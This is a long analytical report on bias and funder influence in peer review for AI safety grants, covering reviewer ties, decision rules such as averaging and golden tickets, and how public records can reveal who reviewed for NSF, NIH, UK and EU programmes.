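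Panels may also favor applicants they have never met. *Similar-to-me effects in the grant application process* (Banal-Estañol, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared the characteristics of panel members and applicants at the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which also helped run the review for the Systemic AI Safety Grants. Panels tended to favor applicants who resembled them, or at least to penalize them less. For instance, panels of scientists who did mostly basic research tended to penalize applicants whose work was more applied, and panels with fewer women tended to penalize teams with more women.

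Banal-Estañol and colleagues report that panels whose members had the strongest research records gave more weight to the quality of the applicants. This could work against people who are new to a field and have little work to show yet.

"Cognitive cronyism" is an older term for a related habit, favoring one's own school of thought. Travis and Collins used the term in 1991 after studying a committee at a British research council, but they did not estimate how common the habit was or how much harm it did.

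| Study | Setting | How the researchers measured closeness | Result | Random assignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | NIH, 93,558 applications | The reviewer had cited the applicant in the past five years | A close permanent member instead of a temporary one added 0.7 percentage points to the chance of funding; committees also judged quality better | No |
| Boudreau and colleagues | US medical school, 2,130 scores | Overlap in research keywords | The closest evaluators scored about one point lower out of ten than the most distant | Yes |
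| Sandström and Hällsten | Swedish medical grants | The applicant had an affiliation with a reviewer | Scores about 15 percent higher, in a study later corrected on another point | No |
| Banal-Estañol and colleagues | UK engineering and physical sciences panels | Similar characteristics, such as gender or type of research | Panels tended to favor applicants like themselves | No |

### How little reviewers agree

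Reviewers disagree so much that an effect of ties can be hard to detect. In the medical school experiment, differences between proposals explained 26 percent of the variation in scores, and differences in how generously evaluators scored explained 19 percent. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers' agreement was sometimes "barely beyond chance."

Averaging several scores helps. Suppose that differences between proposals account for a share *r* of the variation in single scores, and that the rest varies independently from one reviewer to the next. If each proposal gets *n* reviewers, the share for the average score is:

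*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.26, the share is about 41 percent for two reviewers, 51 percent for three, and 83 percent for 14, the average number in the experiment. If AI safety reviewers are like these medical researchers, more than half of the variation in average scores under NSF's new minimum of two reviews comes from the reviewers' own tastes and strictness. Having each reviewer score many proposals lets programs correct for strictness, but not for taste. The Alignment Project's moderation board may have been meant to make this correction.

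Disagreement among reviewers also makes it hard to accuse any particular reviewer of favoritism. A score two points above everyone else's would look suspicious if reviewers normally agreed, but in the experiment the scores for a typical proposal differed by far more than two points.

High agreement can also be misleading. If all three reviewers of a proposal belonged to one funder's network, they might give similar scores because they had learned the same view of which problems matter. The formula would count their shared taste as part of the proposal's quality, and the panel would look unusually reliable. An agency that judged its panels by how well their members agreed would encourage reviewers to become more alike.

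Li also found large differences between NIH committees in how strongly their decisions responded to the quality of proposals. At the median committee, a proposal one standard deviation better had an estimated 6.3 percent higher chance of funding, compared with 13 percent at a committee three-quarters of the way up the ranking. In the bottom quarter to third of committees, better proposals were less likely to be funded, perhaps because those committees were deliberately supporting newer scientists whose work attracts fewer citations. If committees had ignored reviewers' closeness to applicants, the median would have fallen from 6.3 to 4.7 percent, a small change compared with the differences between committees.

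### Ties through a shared funder

None of these four studies measured whether a reviewer and an applicant took money from the same private funder. Researchers studying a single public agency have little reason to check for shared funders. NIH's main research grant is the primary source of money for most academic biomedical laboratories in the United States, so nearly every reviewer and applicant in Li's data had a stake in the same funder. Because nearly all of them shared this tie, it can't explain why some applicants did better than others.

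The closest evidence concerns reviewers who apply for grants themselves. Some researchers have found that funders tend to favor proposals from members of their own reviewer communities. But agencies invite people to review because they are good at research, and reviewing teaches them what a winning proposal looks like. Either could give members an advantage without favoritism.

Li's model helps explain why sharing a funder with the applicant might be worse than working on the same problem. A reviewer who works on the same problem is somewhat biased but can also judge the proposal's quality better. Sharing a funder adds to the bias if the reviewer wants the foundation's other grantees to succeed, and it doesn't in itself help the reviewer judge the proposal. In practice it may help, because foundations bring their grantees together and the reviewer may have heard the applicant present early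 results.

A shared funder could also lead a reviewer to judge an applicant less favorably. Two grantees of the same foundation may be competing for its next grants, and a government award would strengthen the applicant's record. But if a government program paid for the applicant's project, the foundation might have more money left for the reviewer. It's unclear which effect would matter more, or whether reviewers think this far ahead.

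A reviewer's tie to a co-funder might also shift the ranking toward research the funder likes, whoever proposes it. Li's method would miss this because it compares applicants who are close to reviewers with applicants who aren't. If every reviewer on a panel favored the same foundation's priorities, close and distant applicants who shared those priorities would benefit equally, and the comparison would show no favoritism.

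A better test would compare reviewers instead of applicants. A program could find pairs of reviewers with similar expertise, one with a grant from the foundation and one without, and have both score the same proposals. If the foundation's grantees consistently preferred the topics it funds, the cause would probably be either the tie or the foundation's choice of people who already had those preferences. To tell which, the program would need scores from before and after the reviewers received their grants. AI safety may not have enough such pairs for a convincing study in a single round, but several programs could pool their scores.

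### What carries over to AI safety

Reviewers of AI safety proposals very probably also agree little with one another. The medical school's evaluators disagreed widely even though the proposals all concerned one group of diseases, and AI safety researchers don't agree on which problems belong to their field.

AI safety reviewers probably also prefer applicants who are similar to them, because this preference doesn't depend on people knowing each other. If basic researchers on British panels marked down applied work, a panel of complexity theorists might well mark down a proposal to test commercial AI agents, and a panel of company engineers might mark down a proposal for a mathematical proof.

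Li's estimate of the size of the bias almost certainly doesn't apply directly to small AI safety panels. An NIH committee averages the votes of all its members, so each person in a meeting of 30 has little direct effect on the final score. On a panel of three, each reviewer has a third of the votes. A small field is also likely to have more close reviewers. The average NIH applicant had two close reviewers on a committee of 30, but in a narrow part of AI safety, every competent reviewer may have cited every established applicant. Established applicants would then have no advantage over each other, but they might have one over newcomers.

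The NIH evidence is also weakest for newcomers. For scientists who had never held an NIH grant, the estimates were too imprecise to tell whether having a close reviewer helped. Reviewers who cite a young scientist's papers may know the work of the senior scientist who ran the laboratory rather than the young scientist's own. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li worried that a field that looks "clubby" might discourage outsiders from joining. That would hurt AI safety programs that are trying to attract economists and mathematicians, and citation counts wouldn't capture the harm.

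Even a small advantage in scoring can affect a researcher's funding for years. At the Netherlands' main research funder, applicants who scored just above the cutoff for one grant later received more than twice as much further funding as those just below it, according to research cited in *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone of Grant Peer Review*. The two groups had nearly the same scores, so the grant itself probably caused much of the difference. A rejected AI safety researcher may find it even harder to catch up because there are few funders to choose from, particularly if those funders take each other's decisions as a sign of quality.

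The advantage of expertise probably carries over in part to AI safety. People who know a subject should be better at spotting errors in it, whatever the field. But NIH applicants had often done much of the research already, so a reviewer who worked on the same subject may have known that it worked. Many AI safety proposals are at an earlier stage, when even an expert can only guess whether the research will work.

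Citations would also be a worse measure of quality in AI safety than in medicine. If a foundation's grantees mostly cite each other, a reviewer who favors them will seem very good at picking research that later gets cited. This could happen in medicine too, but NIH's reviewers belonged to a much larger community, in which no single group could supply most of the citations. Repeating Li's study in AI safety would require another measure, such as whether independent teams could reproduce the results or whether a developer had adopted the method.

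How far experts' harshness carries over to AI safety programs depends on whether the review is anonymous. These programs usually ask about the team's earlier work, so proposals are rarely anonymous, and in a small field a specialist could often guess the author anyway. Reviewers who know the applicants may hold back criticism they would make of a stranger.

If the harshness does carry over, it could put a field's insiders at a disadvantage. Suppose a program sends a proposal on monitoring language models to three people who study monitoring, and a proposal from economics to three AI researchers who know little economics. Going by the medical school's results, the economics proposal could start with an advantage of up to a point out of ten. Programs that want newcomers may welcome this advantage, but it would depend on which reviewers happened to be available. A program can reduce it by giving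 every proposal a similar mix of specialists and outsiders.

The NIH study is sometimes a reason to keep reviewers who are intellectually close to applicants, since removing their influence would have slightly lowered the quality of funded research. It doesn't justify keeping a reviewer because of a tie to a co-funder. A program loses nothing by replacing that reviewer if it can find someone equally expert who has no tie.

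In a field with few funders, such a replacement may not exist. Where one foundation has supported most of the people who understand a topic, a rule against funder ties would remove most of the experts. The loss would probably be larger than the two to three percent in Li's simulation, because an NIH committee of 30 usually has other members who know something about the subject and a small AI safety panel may not. Asking the expert for advice but not a score would probably remove only part of the bias, since the expert would still decide which flaws to mention.

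## How reviewers' preferences reach the list of awards

How much a reviewer's preference for a funder's agenda affects awards depends on how the program turns reviews into decisions. Some rules dilute a preference that only a few reviewers hold, while others let a single person act on it.

### Five rules for the same panel

In this invented example, five reviewers each give four proposals a score out of ten, and the program can fund only one. The panel also records whether each proposal meets all of the program's criteria.

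| Proposal | Scores | Average | Highest score | Passes every criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool for monitoring language models | 8, 8, 8, 8, 7 | 7.8 | 8 | No, not innovative enough |
| The economics of AI regulation | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 | Yes |
| Tests of commercial AI agents | 7, 7, 7, 6, 6 | 6.6 | 7 | Yes |
| New mathematics for proving AI systems safe | 10, 6, 5, 5, 4 | 6.0 | 10 | No, may not be feasible |

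If the program ranks proposals by average score, the monitoring tool wins. If it requires a pass on every criterion, the monitoring tool is eliminated and the economics proposal wins. If one enthusiastic reviewer can get a proposal funded, the mathematics proposal wins. A company choosing among the proposals that passed might pick the agent tests because it can use the results. An officer with full discretion could pick any of the four.

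Averaging gives each of the five reviewers a fifth of the influence. If two of them each add half a point to a proposal's score, its average rises by only 0.2.

When a proposal must pass every criterion, reviewers' preferences on a single one can block it. A proposal with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each of five criteria has a 59 percent chance of passing them all. If the panel is unsure about the proposal's relevance and the chance of passing that criterion falls to 50 percent, the overall chance falls to 33 percent. If scores were averaged instead, high marks on the other criteria could make up for a low mark on relevance.

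The Alignment Project had this rule. The UK AI Security Institute mentioned its research priorities in the definitions of both relevance and actionability, so a proposal that fitted those priorities poorly could fail on either criterion. But the institute said at its webinar that it would evaluate first-stage applications "holistically," which suggests that sponsors could weigh strengths against weaknesses.

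A pass mark also discards information. Feliciani, Morreau and colleagues (2022), in *Designing grant-review panels for better funding decisions*, simulated panels using the procedures of a national science agency. Panels whose members had more grades to choose from made better choices, as measured by how closely they matched an elite panel's choices. This measure can't reveal a preference that the elite panel shares.

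A champion rule lets one reviewer approve a proposal that the others would reject. In the usual version, called a golden ticket or wildcard, each reviewer can do this once per call. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) names two foundations that use it, Villum Fonden in Denmark and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany. NSF's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposes trials of golden tickets, according to *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026).

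Golden tickets help whichever group is outnumbered. If two of ten panelists have ties to a co-funder, they can each use their ticket to fund a project that the majority dislikes. If eight of the ten have ties, the other two can still fund projects the co-funder would ignore, which would be much harder if scores were averaged.

A reviewer who uses the ticket before seeing other opinions may waste it on a proposal that would have won anyway, but Feliciani points out that one who waits for the discussion may lose the nerve to use it. The pressure to hold back could be strong in a small field, where the other panelists may soon be judging the reviewer's own application. Feliciani suggests asking reviewers to justify their choice and explain why they expected the panel to reject the proposal. This would at least leave a record of personal preferences.

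Wang tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine learning conference. Wang ranked the papers by several rules and compared how often researchers later cited the top papers under each rule. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as papers chosen at random, and placed nearly eight percentile points lower in the citation rankings than papers with the best average scores. Ranking by average score and ranking by how much reviewers disagreed had only 67 of 686 selections in common.

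The results are evidence against the idea that a lone high score reveals hidden quality. They don't settle the question for grants, because a reviewer with a real ticket may know something that the scores don't reflect. Average citations are also a poor measure of rare breakthroughs, which are the main argument for the tickets.

A funder can also decide which reviewers' preferences count most. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round in which 12 evaluators recommended that the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn make $34.3 million in grants, many of them to AI safety groups. The evaluators estimated the value of giving each applicant more money, and Tallinn specified how far to defer to each evaluator. The fund also created a simulated evaluator by averaging the evaluators' estimates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $1,561,000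 on the recommendation of the three evaluators in the "Freedom Track" and nothing from the simulated evaluator. FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated evaluator. These sums are parts of a single allocation, so a zero from the simulated evaluator may only mean that the other evaluators had already recommended enough.

The three Freedom Track evaluators directed $13.99 million in all, and the three Fairness Track evaluators directed $1.8 million. The fund had expected each track to direct $2 million to $4 million. Tallinn's weights and differences in how much the evaluators wanted to spend may explain part of the gap.

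When each funder picks from a common list, its effect on the awards depends on how far its preferences differ from the panel's. Suppose a panel ranks ten equally expensive projects, and a public agency and a company can each pay for three. The company wants only agent testing, and those projects rank second, fifth and ninth. If the agency takes the best of the rest, the winners are the top five and the ninth, so the company's preference has changed one award by replacing the sixth project with the ninth. If the agent-testing projects rank eighth, ninth and tenth, the company's preference changes three awards.

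Budgets can have a similar effect even when preferences don't differ. ERA-LEARN (2015) warned that funders in European joint calls can't follow the common ranking if one of them runs out of money too soon. Two-thirds of the programs that answered its survey put some of their EU subsidy into a common "balancing" pot.

Reviewers' scores can matter much less when one officer chooses the winners. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy technology for the US government. Outside experts score the proposals, but a program director recommends the winners and the agency's head nearly always agrees. They worked out which projects would have won if each program had funded the same number of proposals but chosen those with the highest average scores. Of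 165 completed projects, 55 percent would not have been funded. The figure would have been closer to 69 percent if the directors' choices had been unrelated to the scores, so the averages had only a modest influence.

The directors tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer loved, and another reviewer's low score didn't seem to deter them. Staff also told Goldstein and Kearney that what a director knew about a reviewer sometimes affected how much weight the review got. If an officer chooses this way, one reviewer the officer trusts could count for more than three strangers, and counting the panel's ties wouldn't show this.

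Departing from the scores isn't necessarily favoritism. The projects that the averages would have excluded did about as well as the others on early measures such as publications and patents. (Kearney is an investor at a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.)

### Most rejections came before the panel

The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 of the Alignment Project's 800 or more applications and funded 60. If the total was exactly 800, about 94 percent of the rejections (699 of 740) came at the first stage, where the rules had Research Sponsors, rather than the expert panel, judge quality.

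Eligibility and background checks account for an unknown number of the 699 rejections. Even if they removed 200 applications, the sponsors would still have made 499 of the remaining 540 rejections, or 92 percent. The checks weren't always strict. If a doctoral student led a shortlisted proposal, the UK AI Security Institute planned to ask the team for a new leader instead of rejecting the proposal.

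A study of the panel alone would miss most of the decisions. If the sponsors shared a preference that the panel didn't, the panel could do little about it, because it never saw the proposals that the sponsors had turned down.

### What a half-point preference does at each stage

An example with invented scores shows how the same preference affects the two stages. It uses the Alignment Project's acceptance rates and these assumptions:

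- Five reviewers score each proposal, and the program accepts those whose average is above a cutoff.
- The averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.
- Two of the five reviewers add half a point to any proposal that fits a funder's agenda. These proposals are otherwise no better or worse than the rest.
- The cutoffs stay where they would have been without the preference.

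The preference raises the average score by (2 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.2 points, or 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 standard deviations. A proposal that fits the agenda can therefore be 0.4 standard deviations weaker than one that doesn't and still get through.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted without the preference | 101 of 800, or 13% | 60 of 101, or 59% |
| Cutoff, in standard deviations from the mean | 1.14 above | 0.24 below |
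| Cutoff for a proposal that fits the agenda | 0.74 above | 0.64 below |
| Chance for a proposal that fits the agenda | 23% | 74% |

The preference affects a proposal's overall chance more at the first stage than at the second. It nearly doubles the chance of passing the first stage and raises the chance of passing the second by only about a quarter. The gain in percentage points is larger at the second stage, but a proposal has to pass both stages, so the chances multiply and the overall chance depends on the proportional gains.

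Out of 100 proposals that fit the agenda, between seven and eight would win grants if no reviewers had the preference. About nine would win if only the second-stage reviewers had it, and between 13 and 14 if only the first-stage reviewers did. The last figure is probably too high, since proposals shortlisted only because of the preference would tend to be weaker than the others on the shortlist, and the panel might notice.

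A fixed cutoff makes sense for a program that accepts every proposal above a certain standard. If the number of places is fixed instead, the cutoff rises when many proposals get the extra points. Suppose half of the 800 applications fit the agenda and the shortlist still has 101 places. Applications that fit would have a 17 percent chance of reaching the shortlist and the others a 9 percent chance, so the preference would also lower the chances of applicants whose scores hadn't changed.

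The institute's rules don't specify how many sponsors read each application, and it may have been just one. A single reader's scores vary more than the average of five readers' scores. If sponsors agreed as little as the evaluators in the medical school experiment, the standard deviation would be about 0.78 points instead of 0.5. With the cutoff again set to accept 13 percent, a proposal that fits the agenda would have a 31 percent chance of acceptance with a sympathetic sponsor and a 13 percent chance with any other. If two in five sponsors were sympathetic, its overall chance would be about 20 percent, close to the figure for five readers, but the outcome would depend much more on which sponsor read it.

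### Do funders' networks reproduce funders' priorities?

This claim is true only if three conditions hold. Recruiting through a funder's network has to bring in more reviewers with ties to the funder than a fair sample of the qualified field would contain. Those reviewers have to favor the funder's agenda more than equally expert colleagues do. The decision rule also has to allow that preference to affect which proposals receive awards.

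Even then, recruitment explains only part of the result. Suppose one in five qualified people has a tie to the funder, and everyone with a tie adds the half point. A representative panel of five would include one such person, which would raise a fitting proposal's first-stage chance from 13 to 17 percent. Recruiting through the network would put a second on the panel and raise the chance to 23 percent. Network recruitment would therefore account for a little over half of the total increase.

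Awards can also match a funder's agenda for reasons unrelated to who the reviewers are, most obviously the wording of the call. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, studied a Swedish research foundation's calls on specific topics. Applicants' research moved toward those topics more than the research of comparable scientists who didn't apply. The shift was about as large among rejected applicants as among winners, so the reviewers' choice of winners can't explain it. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have fully separated the effect of the call from differences between scientists who apply and those who don't.

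If the wording were the whole explanation, rejected proposals should fit the agenda about as well as funded ones. This test is less clear when the criteria favor fit, as the Alignment Project's did, because reviewers who follow them will favor proposals that fit, whether or not those reviewers have ties. Comparing scores from matched reviewers with and without ties would help. If only those with ties give extra credit for fit, the wording isn't the cause.

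The mix of applicants could also explain a match. People who already work on a funder's favorite topics are more likely to hear about the call and have a proposal ready. To check this, a program can compare the share of proposals that fit the agenda among applications, on the shortlist and among awards. If half of the applications and half of the awards fit, the selection process hasn't favored proposals that fit. In the example with 101 places, the share would rise from 50 percent of applications to about 66 percent of the shortlist. Chance alone would rarely move the share on a list that long by more than ten points.

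The UK AI Security Institute could do this for the Alignment Project without identifying anyone by publishing the number of proposals in each priority area at each stage. It can count them because its form asked every applicant to choose the area closest to their proposal.

The share could also rise because the proposals that fit were better. Funders sometimes choose a topic because it is promising, and if reviewers with no connection to them agree, their scores should favor the same proposals. A program can also compare the results of projects that only just won. If reviewers gave extra points for fit, the fitting projects in this group had less merit than the others and should produce worse results on average. With only 60 awards, though, few projects will be close to the cutoff, and someone outside the funder's network would have to judge the results.

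In some programs, the funders may also influence which proposals win. The Alignment Project's funders could score proposals separately, so if the awards match a company's interests, the company's own scores might be the reason. Comparing the panel's ranking with the final list would show whether this happened.

Luck also makes it hard to draw conclusions from one round. In an Australian study that Wang cites, 59 percent of 620 funded grants would sometimes have gone unfunded with different reviewers. Awards can favor a funder's topics in one year just because of which reviewers were available.

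The claim is plausible, but a list of awards can't establish it. Most of the tests require scores or rejected proposals, which only the programs have. For the Alignment Project, the call for proposals and the first-stage screening probably affected what kind of research got funded more than the composition of the expert panel did.

### When shared priorities are legitimate

A program with a mission has good reason to want reviewers who share it. The Alignment Project funds research on two questions, set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. A reviewer who was certain that no AI system would ever attempt such actions would have reason to reject nearly every proposal, and so would not help the panel decide which projects serve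 the mission best.

The funders gave their money for this purpose, and applicants knew about it before they applied. People who think the purpose is mistaken can object to the program itself, and taxpayers have a particular right to do so when public money is involved. Reviews of proposals would be a poor way to raise that objection, since applicants would be harmed by it.

This argument is much weaker for preferences about methods. The UK AI Security Institute warned that it describes some of its priority areas in more detail largely because it and its collaborators have worked on them, not because they matter more. A reviewer who favored the detailed areas for that reason would reproduce the habits of the institute's network, against the institute's own advice. The institute also told applicants that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, so a panel that always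 favored one could not cite the mission to justify this.

A useful test of a preference is whether the funder would be willing to state it in the call for proposals. A funder would be embarrassed to state that it prefers people who have attended its workshops, but it could easily state that it wants research on keeping AI systems under human control, and applicants could then decide whether to apply.

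A program can also require reviewers to agree on the goal while looking for ones who disagree about how to reach it. A reviewer who cares about the problem but doubts the funder's favorite approach is well placed to find that approach's weaknesses. The funder's own network may contain few such people, because the funder has mostly supported people who find the approach promising.

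## What public records reveal about reviewers

Outsiders can sometimes learn who the reviewers were, though they can't see the scores or the rejected proposals. With a reviewer's name, they can look up that person's employers and grants in a few minutes. Whether they can get the name depends mostly on which organization holds the list, because disclosure laws apply to organizations, and a program's co-funders may fall under several laws or none.

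### What NSF promises and what it keeps

NSF promises on its reviewer form to keep "your identity as a reviewer of specific proposals" confidential as far as possible. It also forbids reviewers to reveal one another's identities. Because the promise protects the link between a person and a proposal, a professor can probably mention having served on an NSF panel, and many do on their CVs. NSF could probably also name everyone who reviewed for a large program, as long as nobody could work out who had read which proposal.

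According to its notice for the *Reviewer/Proposal File and Associated Records*, NSF indefinitely keeps a file of each reviewer's name and the titles and numbers of the proposals they reviewed. NSF can share names with other federal agencies looking for reviewers, but it has exempted the parts of the file that would identify reviewers from people's usual right to see records about themselves.

NSF has also made its reviewers easier to count by adding them to its central account system. According to its *Account Management* page, panelists joined in March 2023, two months before the first deadline for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and reviewers who work alone joined in April 2024. NSF expected the change to improve its analysis of reviewers, though nothing suggests that the accounts include grants from foundations.

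### Panels as advisory committees

US law treats NSF's panels as federal advisory committees. The Association of American Universities (AAU) explains that these committees must give public notice of meetings, provide access to records and balance the points of view of their members. The law has exceptions, and reviewers who send in separate opinions without meeting don't form a committee. NSF allowed both panels and separate reviews in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

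The General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees, keeps a free online database with an entry for each one that includes a section for members. Three of NSF's committees matched the three divisions behind Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, so their entries for 2023 and 2024 are the place to start. But even a complete list of members would show only that someone reviewed for NSF, not for which program, because each committee covers all of a division's panels. These lists can also be very long. In a renewal notice in the Federal Register (2026), NSF described one committee, for graduate education, with up to 4,000 members and more than 108 meetings.

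The notice also shows that NSF uses "balance" to mean a spread of disciplines, institutions and regions, so a panel made up entirely of one foundation's grantees could meet that standard.

NSF's web page *Proposal Review Panels* lists the dates and hours of upcoming meetings, with a contact for each. Six computing panels began two-day meetings on December 3, 2026, for example, but the page doesn't identify their programs or members. The contact's name can help identify the program, because NSF usually publishes which officers run each one. If archived copies of the page survive from 2023 and 2024, a researcher could search them for the four officers who ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Officers often handle several programs, so this would give only likely meeting dates.

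NSF's panel listings have become less specific. In May 2026, NSF had separate committees for areas such as computer networks and intelligent systems. By November, it listed all its computing panels under one committee for the whole directorate, using a number that had belonged to the cyberinfrastructure committee. Anyone comparing years by committee number would mistake this change for a large increase in cyberinfrastructure panels.

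Committee of Visitors reports are easier to get, since NSF posts them online with its replies. The reports omit reviewers' names, but NSF's rules for the reviewer file allow committee members to see them. A committee could therefore check a co-funded program's reviewers against the foundation's list of grants and publish only the number of matches. NSF would have to ask for this check, because the usual review of a division doesn't require it. NSF's agency-wide reviewer statistics can't replace the check, since they don't report small programs separately.

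### What information requests have yielded

Anyone can request NSF's records under the Freedom of Information Act. NSF asks requesters to label the request clearly, describe the records in as much detail as possible and agree to pay any fees. The Office of Inspector General handles requests for its own records separately.

Attempts to identify reviewers have had mixed results. The D.C. Circuit's *Wanda Henke and Robert Henke v. United States Department of Commerce* (1996) concerned two engineers whose company had applied unsuccessfully to NSF. A panel of 12 considered their proposal along with 36 other proposals, and four panelists wrote comments on it. NSF gave the Henkes all 12 names but refused to identify the four. The court upheld the refusal because the reviewers' form had expressly promised them confidentiality.

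The Henkes used the Privacy Act, which lets people request records about themselves, so the case doesn't entitle a journalist or researcher to the same list. But it shows that NSF once gave a rejected applicant the names of a whole panel.

NSF was less forthcoming in a later Freedom of Information Act case, *Amiri v. National Science Foundation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021). Ali Amiri, who claimed to have worked on an NSF grant as a graduate student, requested all records about the grant. NSF missed the 20-day legal deadline, and Amiri sued before it finished its search. NSF eventually found 549 pages and withheld material on at most 38. The withheld material included the panel's rankings, which the court accepted as part of the agency's private deliberations.

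According to the Department of Justice's case summary, *Amiri v. Nat'l Science Found* (2021), NSF also withheld the panel members' identities to protect their privacy. NSF had accidentally released some personal information in one copy of the file, but the court sealed those pages and ruled that the mistake didn't cancel anyone's right to privacy.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because Amiri asked about a particular grant. Naming the panel would have connected its members to that proposal. A request for everyone who reviewed in a large program over two years would connect reviewers to proposals much less closely. The requester in Department of Energy (2022) argued similarly that anyone could get the same names by asking for all the reviewers hired in a set period. NSF might still refuse on privacy grounds. Under its rules, NSF voluntarily releases exempt records when it foresees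 no harm, but nobody can enforce this policy in court.

A public records request that doesn't ask for reviewers' names has a better chance of succeeding. NSF almost certainly has a written agreement with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, since they gave NSF money and NSF gave them access to reviews. That agreement could show whether the observers attended panel meetings and whether they could suggest reviewers. Emails between NSF's officers and the philanthropies would be even more useful. NSF's copies are federal records, though the philanthropies don't have to release theirs.

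Those emails may not last much longer. The court in Amiri's case described an NSF policy of deleting program officers' email after three years unless it was saved in an award's official file. If the policy hasn't changed, NSF deleted most messages about recruiting the first round's reviewers during 2026, and in early 2027 it will start deleting messages about the second round, which had its deadline in January 2024. The three-year limit didn't cover supervisors' email, so messages copied to a division director may survive.

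The Scientist's *NSF Refuses to Hand Over Reviews* reports that in 2013 NSF refused even the chair of the House science committee, who had asked for the reviews of five social science grants. NSF offered instead to explain why it had funded the projects.

### NIH publishes the names

The National Institutes of Health publishes the names of its reviewers, which NSF avoids doing. Its *Scientific Review Group (SRG) Roster Index* links to the members of standing committees and of the special panels NIH sets up for particular calls. A roster in the usual format, such as NIH's *Meeting Roster* (2024) for an advisory council, gives each member's name, job title, department and university, which is enough to look up most people's grants. NIH already had rosters online in 2004.

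NIH does not publish who reviewed which application. The Federal Register's *Center For Scientific Review; Notice of Closed Meetings* (2026) shows that NIH also closes its meetings, under the same two legal exemptions that NSF uses. An agency can therefore hold a private meeting and still publish who attended.

To protect reviewers, NIH forbids applicants from contacting committee members about an application before or after the review, and it can withdraw the application of anyone who does.

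The special panels would be the closest model for a program like Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. If NIH had run that program, an outsider could probably have checked in an afternoon whether the panelists had ties to its funders.

### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The institute took applications for the Alignment Project through the department's funding portal, so the department should hold the applications, and very probably the list of reviewers.

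Anyone in the world can email the department a request, and it normally has 20 working days to reply. It can refuse if finding the information would cost too much. It can also withhold personal information, which would probably include the names of outside reviewers who expected anonymity. Totals are harder to withhold unless the groups are so small that people could be identified. A good first request would cover how many people sat on the panel, how many worked for companies, how many declared a conflict and whether any funder submitted scores. The institute's published account leaves that last question open, and the department could answer it without identifying anyone.

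The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) has long been more open about its own competitions. It publishes the members of many of its panels and how the panels ranked the proposals, so outsiders can compare a panel's membership with its results. The experts who send in written reviews beforehand stay anonymous. EPSRC helped run the review for the Systemic AI Safety Grants, so applicants have a good argument for asking it to name that panel too. It is also subject to the Freedom of Information Act.

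When Parliament created ARIA in 2022, it exempted the agency from the Freedom of Information Act. Ministers argued that information requests would burden a small organization that was supposed to move fast. Critics pointed out that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US agency that inspired ARIA, has to answer such requests.

The exemption matters because ARIA creates the records an outsider would want. Under its 2024 procedure, at least three experts besides the programme director review each full proposal, two of them from outside the agency. The outside experts sign confidentiality agreements. Programme directors have to justify their choices at an internal meeting, and the chief executive approves the final list. Outsiders have no right under the act to see records of any of this. The document describing the procedure is on ARIA's website, though each page is marked "Not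 for public distribution".

People can still ask government departments for whatever ARIA has sent them, but a department has little reason to hold a list of ARIA's reviewers.

### Europe

Large funders can routinely name their reviewers, as two European Union bodies do, though no EU body runs any of the jointly funded programs covered here. The European Research Council, which funds research in every discipline, publishes the names of its panel members by competition and subject. An outsider can see who sat on a computer science panel, but not who read a particular proposal.

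At least once a year, the European Commission must publish the names and areas of expertise of the outside experts who evaluate proposals for its main research program. These lists cover so many competitions that they reveal little about any one of them. They are more useful for checking whether a particular person has reviewed for the Commission than for working out who sat on a given panel.

### Traces of reviewers in private programs

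Companies and foundations don't have to answer freedom of information requests. Neither do the AI Safety Fund's past and present managers, because both are private organizations. Anyone studying the fund's reviewers has to rely on what people and institutions choose to publish.

CVs are probably the best source. Universities often count reviewing when they promote people, so academics have a reason to list it. Company researchers have less reason, so a search of CVs will find too many professors and too few engineers. The entries can also be vague. "Grant reviewer, AI safety" could refer to half a dozen programs.

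University news pages are more specific, but they tend to announce honors rather than routine work. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* reports Lincoln's appointment to the Alignment Project's board. Most of the item is an excerpt from the project's announcement, so it adds little independent evidence. A careless reader could also easily count Lincoln as a reviewer.

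Acknowledgments can also mislead readers about who selected a grantee. The National Science Foundation required grantees in its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program to credit both NSF and its partners in their papers. NSF's sample wording includes thanks to Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures for funds "provided to the National Science Foundation." Someone searching papers for Open Philanthropy's name might record these researchers as its grantees, although NSF chose them. Any count of ties to funders should keep such grants separate.

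Published conflict policies show which ties a fund takes seriously, though they don't identify anyone. If a policy covers friendships and shared housing but not grants from the fund's donors, the fund probably has no record of reviewers' ties to those donors to release.

Once a reviewer's name is known, foundations' grant databases are useful because they often include a project's purpose and sometimes its lead researcher. Tax returns provide a check on these databases. US private foundations must file a public return, Form 990-PF, that lists their grants, and other large nonprofits file Form 990, which lists most sizable grants to US organizations. These returns can appear a year or more after the grant, and they usually name the university rather than the professor.

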